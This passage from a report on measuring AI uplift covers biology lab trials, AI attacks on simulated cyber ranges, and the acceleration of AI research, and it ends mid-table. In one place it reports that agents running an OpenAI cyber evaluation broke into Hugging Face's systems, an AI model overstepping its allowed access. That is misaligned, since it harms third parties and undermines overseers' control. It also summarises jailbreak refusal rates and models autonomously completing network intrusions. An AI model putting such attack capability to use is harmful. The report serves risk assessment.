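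It also affects the comparison with the laboratory trial, whose 0.79 is a ratio of success rates. At the internet group's success rate, the trial's upper limit of 2.62 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.0, just above the computer study's lower limit of 2.63. The intervals overlap slightly, so the contrast between the studies is less certain than the point estimates alone suggest. But an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised completion in the laboratory from 6.6% to about 23%, and the trial's results make a benefit that large unlikely.

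The settings differ in ways that would produce such a gap. On a written question, the model's answer can be the finished product, so H is close to 1 and success depends almost entirely on K. In the laboratory, a novice has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand, perhaps over several days.

Users limited the models' performance even on computer-based tasks. On one set of questions, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Models generally helped people, but on a long design problem, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models lost most of their advantage on this problem because participants were given the key scientific paper and didn't have to search for it. If they are right, models helped on other tasks partly by finding information. The design-problem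 result is uncertain because participants did not receive one section of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and the study randomly assigned only the 47 who did the coding tasks. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The comparison is weak evidence of how a novice would fare against an expert in a laboratory.

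### Wrong advice in the laboratory

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrated on one core task, in which people had to choose the right parts and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. The choice needed only a computer, so the models should have been able to help with it.

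| Model group | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right parts | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60, 29 ended up with a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several parts, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Counting all 56 gave a success rate of only 21%, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

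Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan, so K was 48% for this group. Seventeen of those 29 still failed, and H may have been as high as 41%. Both planning and manual work were therefore obstacles. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and H had stayed at 41%, about 25 of them would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned badly may also have been worse at the manual work.

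Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the bad planning to the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. The trial measured the uplift from mid-2025 models and did not test how uplift changes with model capability, so its result is a poor guide to how much current models would help novices, at least on this task.

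Better advice on old questions doesn't show that more novices would succeed. They would still have to ask for the advice and follow it, and in the trial they also had to complete two other core tasks. Finding out would require a new trial comparing people using current models with people using only the internet, because testing a model on saved conversations leaves out what the person would have done next.

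### No clear answer yet from newer evidence

No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Active Site intends to repeat it, and METR's post proposes trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled people a bigger obstacle than cost, partly because adding another model to an existing trial is easy. But detecting differences between models would also require more participants, or outcomes that more people achieve. A task that about half of novices complete gives a much clearer comparison than one that 6% complete, but it is further from the outcome that matters.

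The UK AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times more likely than those using the internet to write a workable plan for the kind of task the trial imitated, which is evidence about K. The institute also reported that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts when experiments went wrong, which would raise H. But Transformer's account gives no success rate for novices without a model, which matters because more than half of the internet group in Active Site's trial succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard.

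Developers have started to test abilities that could affect hands-on work more directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which models must interpret raw experimental data. Tests that use images chosen for scientific papers can miss how ambiguous everyday results are. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still has weaknesses. A model that reads such results well could help a novice decide what to do next, but the novice would still have to carry out that step. Even trained scientists seem to get less help at this stage. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory.

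Novices can also raise H by practising, without help from a model. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people often treat very different skills as one barrier. *Tacit knowledge*, or know-how that is hard to write down or teach, includes both simple manual techniques and the judgement of an experienced scientist. They estimate that a beginner can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the easiest routes to misuse need mainly the basic skills.

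These estimates come from the experience of SecureBio's scientists. The trial partly supports them, since most participants learned one basic skill within weeks. But only about 6% completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, so people who learn separate techniques quickly may still fail to complete a longer piece of work. Whether H is a lasting obstacle depends on which skills a project needs and how long the person is willing to practise.

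### Novices and experts

Most trials study novices, because there are far more of them and a model that replaced years of training would widen the pool of possible attackers. Some researchers worry more about people who already have training. Suppose the chance of hands-on success is 0.1 for a novice and 0.8 for an expert, and a model raises K from 0.2 to 0.5 for both. The novice's overall chance of success rises from 2% to 5%, and the expert's from 16% to 40%. Both chances grow 2.5-fold, but the expert's rises by 24 percentage points and the novice's by 3.

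This is also why expert uplift could come first. Experts need less from the model, so their success rate can become dangerously high at a capability level where novices' is still low. Hong and colleagues add that experts are better at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers, which they suggest may be why AI has sped up trained scientists but done little for the novices in their trial.

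The argument is weaker for work that experts already understand. If an expert's K is 0.95 without a model, a model can add almost nothing. Experts benefit most where they too lack knowledge, such as in developing something new. The number of people in each group also matters. In the example above, eight novices gain as much in total as one expert, so if more than eight novices tried for every expert, novices would account for most of the additional successes. Laboratory trials can't measure how many people in either group would want to try.

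In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new ones. Anthropic assumed that a significant benefit for novices was possible without waiting for a laboratory trial to show one. That is reasonable because the only large trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

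In November, Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on one of two difficult research scenarios (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

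So the model appears to save experts a lot of time without yet giving them a workable result. The time savings are estimates rather than comparisons with teams that had no model, and a written report can't show what would happen in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift for experts. According to METR's post, such a trial would be hard to run because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

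Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was only a modest improvement, but expects some later model to bring a step change and doubts that Anthropic's tests would detect it in advance. That concern is plausible if poor judgement is the bottleneck keeping the feasibility scores low. The scores could then stay low for several more models and rise quickly once a model's judgement improves, because the experts already have the hands-on skill and the models already do the literature review and analysis well.

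## Cyberattacks: when the outcome depends on the defender and the budget

Unlike a biology experiment, breaking into a computer network can get harder as AI models improve, because the network's owner can use similar models to find and fix weaknesses first. The effect of a better model on cyberattacks therefore depends on how defenders use it, and also on how much the attacker can spend.

### Attack minus defence

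A simple model of this contest gives the attacker a strength A and the defender a strength D, on the same scale. The attacker's chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

This is the logistic curve with a slope of 1 and with the task's difficulty replaced by the defence. A depends on the attacker's model, tools and computing budget. D depends on how well the owner has designed the network, how quickly they install security updates and whether anyone is watching for intruders. P depends only on the difference between A and D, so it stays the same if both rise by two units. In the table below, D starts at 2.

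| Attack strength A | Defence stays at 2 | Defence rises half as fast | Defence rises equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 73% | 12% |

If defences rise half as fast as attacks, an attacker needs 8.8 more units of strength, instead of 4.4, to go from a 10% success rate to 90%.

A test with fixed defences corresponds to the second column. Models that keep improving will eventually beat it every time, even if real networks are no easier to attack than before. Such a test measures the response curve, but forecasting real attacks also requires knowing how fast defences are improving, and on which networks. Criminals can often choose their targets, so poorly defended networks are likely to be attacked first.

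### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK's AISI measures attack ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks, because a real attack may have to link dozens of steps and shorter security exercises test one skill at a time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of them, but the ranges were harder.

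| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
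| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

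Zero Energy is much better defended. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike the earlier ranges, which had a weak path for models to find, it had no planted way in. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions that made the attack easier:

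- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions.
- A set-up error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one built-in protection that worked badly in the simulation.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. But AISI noted that the models might have done better with better agent software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. The tests are good evidence that the Astra models can get through a carefully built network when nobody is responding to the attack, but poor evidence of how they would do against a competent security team.

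### A sudden new ability or a pass mark

Counting only complete attacks makes progress on The Last Ones look more abrupt than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the April version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Complete attacks rose from none to three in ten, but if both models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would still have gone to one model about 21% of the time. Under the constant-error formula for long tasks, the later rise from three to six in ten requires the error rate per step to fall only from about 3.7% to 1.6%. Gradual improvement that eventually became enough to complete the attack is the better explanation for the results on this range.

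The computing budget also affects which models pass. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. Mythos Preview might have finished no runs with a smaller budget, and Opus 4.6 might have finished some with a larger one.

Added software can have a similar effect. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network. A cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between the models. Anyone who saw only the original ranking would have concluded that the ability first appeared with Mythos.

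Zero Energy is harder to explain as a gradual gain. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least about 78%. AISI also reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. If Zero Energy requires original research at some point, that step would stop any model that can't do it, and the success rate would rise steeply once a model could.

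Tests with many separate tasks show a smaller difference between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives these success rates on challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

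The largest of these gains, on the easy challenges, multiplies the odds of success by about 10. The same gain would raise a 10% success rate only to about 54%, so the rise on Zero Energy was unusually steep. (The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.) The two sets of results are compatible, because averaging over many challenges smooths out sudden jumps on individual ones. Attack skill in general seems to have improved a lot but not all at once, while success on one network went from never to always between two models. The size of the gap between those models may explain part of that jump.

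AISI's estimates of cyber time horizons also suggest rapid growth. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months. Newer models have since exceeded the projections. These estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The smaller limit would have stopped a typical run there after about 3% of its tokens.

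### Time and money after the success rate reaches 100%

The two Astra models have the same success rate on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The extra speed would matter on a defended network. If a security team took 24 hours to notice and shut out an intruder, more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would finish in time, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's would. A team that responded within five hours would have stopped every run by either model. The success rate on the undefended range can no longer measure improvement, but the outcome against a real security team could still change considerably.

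Low cost matters because an attacker can try again. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability P, the average cost of one success is c / P. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, defences that stop 95% of runs would raise the average cost of a break-in from $168 to $3,360, which is still little for a valuable target. Stopping 99.9% would raise it to $168,000. This assumes the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. A defender who detects the first failed attempt and fixes the weakness behind it makes later attempts harder, so measuring detection only by its effect on a single run can understate its value.

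### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model meets either one by satisfying at least one of two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attacks | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | Devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
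| Software flaws | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
| Response | Stronger security and safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The conditions for High count only if the model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. The concern at High is mostly the volume of existing kinds of attack, while at Critical it is attacks that defenders have not seen before.

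The word "hardened" makes these thresholds depend partly on defence. If the owners of important systems improve their security, a target that counts as hardened next year will be more difficult to attack than one that counts today, so a model could meet the definition now but not then. This is reasonable for a policy about harm, because harm depends on A − D. But evaluators have to keep updating their targets, and a model's rating can become outdated even if the model stays the same.

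AISI's results are a useful outside check on where OpenAI put the boundary between High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and both Astra models as Critical, and their results on Zero Energy split the same way. Zero Energy's design closely matches the Critical condition about whole attacks, because the models received a goal and no instructions. AISI said the results support the Critical ratings, although Zero Energy had no active defenders, which made it an easier target than many hardened networks would be.

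### What OpenAI did as Astra approached Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as having High capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent for risky actions.

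A separate incident had added to the pressure when agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI said in its 18 August statement on pacing model development that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI also estimated that ongoing monitoring, one of its safeguards, used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

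OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected the training data included some of the answers, so it built another test from newer flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test as well. In expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

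In the same statement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so the framework's full halt on development never took effect. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and had a release plan within about four weeks of its first warning. This response was narrower than "halt further development" suggests, though the framework requires the halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

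The Critical rating also did not stop OpenAI from offering Astra to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations first, then for paying users over the following days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still too high to rely on refusals alone against someone who keeps trying, so OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect and block misuse.

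### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve its alignment work and the security protecting its models from theft. Anthropic had not announced that a model had crossed a threshold, and it said it was not responding to a particular incident.

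*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough. Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, six weeks of progress lets models complete cyber tasks that are about 23% longer. The delay therefore gives defenders a little extra time, but only if other developers don't release an equally capable model first, and it doesn't affect models already available. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called for rules that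 would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improved too.

### What patching and AI-assisted defence do to the curve

Fixing flaws raises D, which moves the attacker's curve to the right, so a given success rate requires a more capable model. How far it moves depends on timing. Suppose attack and defence each gain r units a month from better models, but one side benefits from each improvement L months before the other. That side then leads by r × L units. If r is 0.5 and the two sides are otherwise equal, attackers succeed 12% of the time when they are four months behind and 88% of the time when they are four months ahead.

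Restricted release can give defenders this kind of lead until attackers get a comparable model without effective safeguards. The obvious source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that one such model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. That suggests a lead of only a few months, although the gap could be larger on long attacks. If defenders get a model four months early but take four months to install the resulting fixes, they lose their lead.

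Models help defenders find security flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which specialists used frontier models to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code. The two bodies warned that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. AISI used models to search its own cloud systems and found several settings that weakened security. The methods that required more human work gave more conclusive results, so shortages of skilled staff may limit how quickly defenders benefit. Neither exercise measured whether organisations fix flaws before attackers can use them.

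Defence is also likely to improve unevenly. A large technology company can scan its software continuously and respond to intrusions at any hour, while a small hospital may run old systems that it can't easily update. As attackers' models improve, their success rates could stay flat against the company but rise steeply against the hospital. An average over all networks would show a moderate rise, which wouldn't be accurate for either one.

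## Automating AI research: when gains feed back into capability

AI research produces the next model, so if a better model speeds up research, the next improvement arrives sooner and may speed up research again. How much each gain in capability speeds up research therefore affects how fast capability itself grows. Helping someone break into a network has no such effect, because it doesn't make the model more capable.

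The pace of research is the outcome that matters here. It might reach a ceiling, because researchers do many things besides writing code, and any work that models can't speed up becomes a bottleneck.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the size of that limit. It comes from computing, where extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. Applied to research, it is:

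speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that models can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and models can help with 80 of them, so f is 0.8. If they make that part 5 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 16 and the project takes 36 days in total, a speed-up of 2.8. If they make it 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. Even if the models worked instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

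| Share that models speed up (f) | That share 5 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 100 |

A better model probably raises both s and f, because it does the already automated work faster and takes over some work that earlier models couldn't do. If only s rises, each new model speeds up research by less than the one before. The pace can then pick up sharply when a model becomes good enough at one of the remaining jobs, such as choosing which experiments to run. If the automated work is done 100 times faster, raising f from 95% to 99% triples the speed-up, although models have taken over only another 4% of the original work.

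The law also assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. In practice, they can do more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In a note on coding agents, METR (2026) used a more general formula from economics that allows for this. In the same letters, it is:

speed-up = (f × s^(σ−1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ−1))

The new term, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of work. When σ is 0, it can't replace them at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With f at 0.8 and s at 100, the speed-up is 4.8 when σ is 0, about 13 when σ is 0.5, and about 40 as σ approaches 1. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 5 when σ is 0 or 25 when σ is 0.5, but it has no limit when σ reaches 1. Amdahl's ceiling of 5 therefore holds only if researchers have no way to work around the slow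 part. METR did not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tried a range.

### When faster research produces better models

So far, each speed-up describes one model. To see what feedback adds, suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop without AI help, and later generations do their share of the work in almost no time.

| Generation | f stays at 80% | Human share halves each time | Human share halves, research needed doubles |
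|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 12 |

If f stays at 80%, progress becomes five times faster and stays at that pace. If each generation halves the work left for people, progress keeps accelerating, and all the later generations together take no more than another 12 months. But improvements may also get harder to find. If each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, the doubling exactly cancels the halving, and the pace stays constant.

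The accelerating case can't continue indefinitely, because training runs and data centre construction take time however good the ideas are. If every generation needed a training run of at least three months, no generation could take less time than that. A developer could still go through several generations at increasing speed before reaching that limit.

### The same research task with two models

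In a pilot, METR measured how much a better model speeds up one piece of AI research. It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them up to eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

As with the attacks on Zero Energy, the time taken can keep falling after the final result has levelled off. Suppose a script's hardware prevents it from running in less than 10 minutes, and people with either model could cut its running time from 60 minutes to 10 within eight hours. The final results would be identical, but the people with the better model would finish hours earlier and could start on something else. AI research as a whole can therefore keep accelerating even when better models no longer improve the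 final result of each separate task.

The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure the uplift from using AI over using none. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, which probably suits models better than deciding what to research. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports. If researchers spent half their time on work like this and the rest of their work got no faster, Amdahl's law would turn the 1.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.3. The figure also counts only active human time, so it leaves out time spent waiting for an agent or an experiment to finish, which still delays the next model.

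### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has a capability threshold for automated research. The policy covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. One reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers in the policy very quickly. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

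- Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

The second condition requires the doubling to be relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. A single jump to a faster but steady pace, as when f stays at 80%, would therefore not be enough.

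AI could double the speed of research years before it could fully substitute for human researchers. Full substitution requires f, the share of research work that is automated, to be close to 100%. By Amdahl's law, research could double in speed with f only slightly above 50%, if the automated part became fast enough.

Doubling research speed or productivity is not the same as doubling progress, as Anthropic points out in a footnote. In its example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 81 times. If researchers became twice as productive and this doubled their progress on algorithms, while compute still only tripled, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient and the combined improvement would be 27 times, or one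 and a half years of normal progress. Reaching 81 times with the same compute would require three years of normal progress on algorithms in one year.

Even doubling the rate of progress on algorithms could require more than doubling researchers' productivity, since more productive researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments or find that the easy improvements are gone. METR's *Notes* describes a July 2026 argument by Thomas Kwa that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the output of individual researchers. Kwa based this on Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. As a rough check, if σ is 1 and coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, eight times as much code implies a doubling of output (the cube root of 8 is 2), assuming the extra code is as useful as the old code. Even if Kwa was right,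 Anthropic's models could still have been improving at less than twice the earlier rate.

### Saturated tests and a staff survey

Anthropic at first relied heavily on testing individual models and asking its staff, but both turned out to be poor ways to locate the threshold.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that the model was far from automating research. METR reviewed the report and considered the survey weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and METR had previously found that people are poor at judging how AI affects their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility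 that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated and that the company still rated the risk low, but with less confidence. Model 2 scored below the maximum on Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, but nobody knows what score would mean a model could fully replace them. In November, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models.

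Once the tests were saturated, the pace of progress became the more useful evidence. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

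METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so the evidence could not settle the matter.

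### METR's October assessment

METR also concluded that by the autumn Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimates below, which compare the recent pace with that earlier period.

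| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers were included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores, rather than Anthropic's, would be misleading.

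The index also has no natural unit, so steady progress would look like acceleration if points near the top of the scale took less real improvement to gain. METR's time horizons, which use a different scale, give some support for acceleration because their doubling time has also nearly halved, but they cover several developers and a longer history.

The shape of the trend depends on which models people can see, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving itself). Mowshowitz writes that the public models fit a single step at Mythos with little other change in pace, but adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People who see only the public models could therefore mistake a continuing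 acceleration for a jump that is already over.

The threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would still meet the policy's condition on causes, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

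METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's AI R&D from accelerating further over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to whether Anthropic is in the accelerating case or the steady one, but outsiders can check very little of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are probably easier to automate than choosing a research direction.

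METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports.

### The November determination

Anthropic changed its position within two weeks, as Zinner traces through successive versions of the prospectus the company filed for its share sale. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold for doubled progress. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

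In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as calling this assessment uncertain but saying that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff.

| | Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | Prospectus, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
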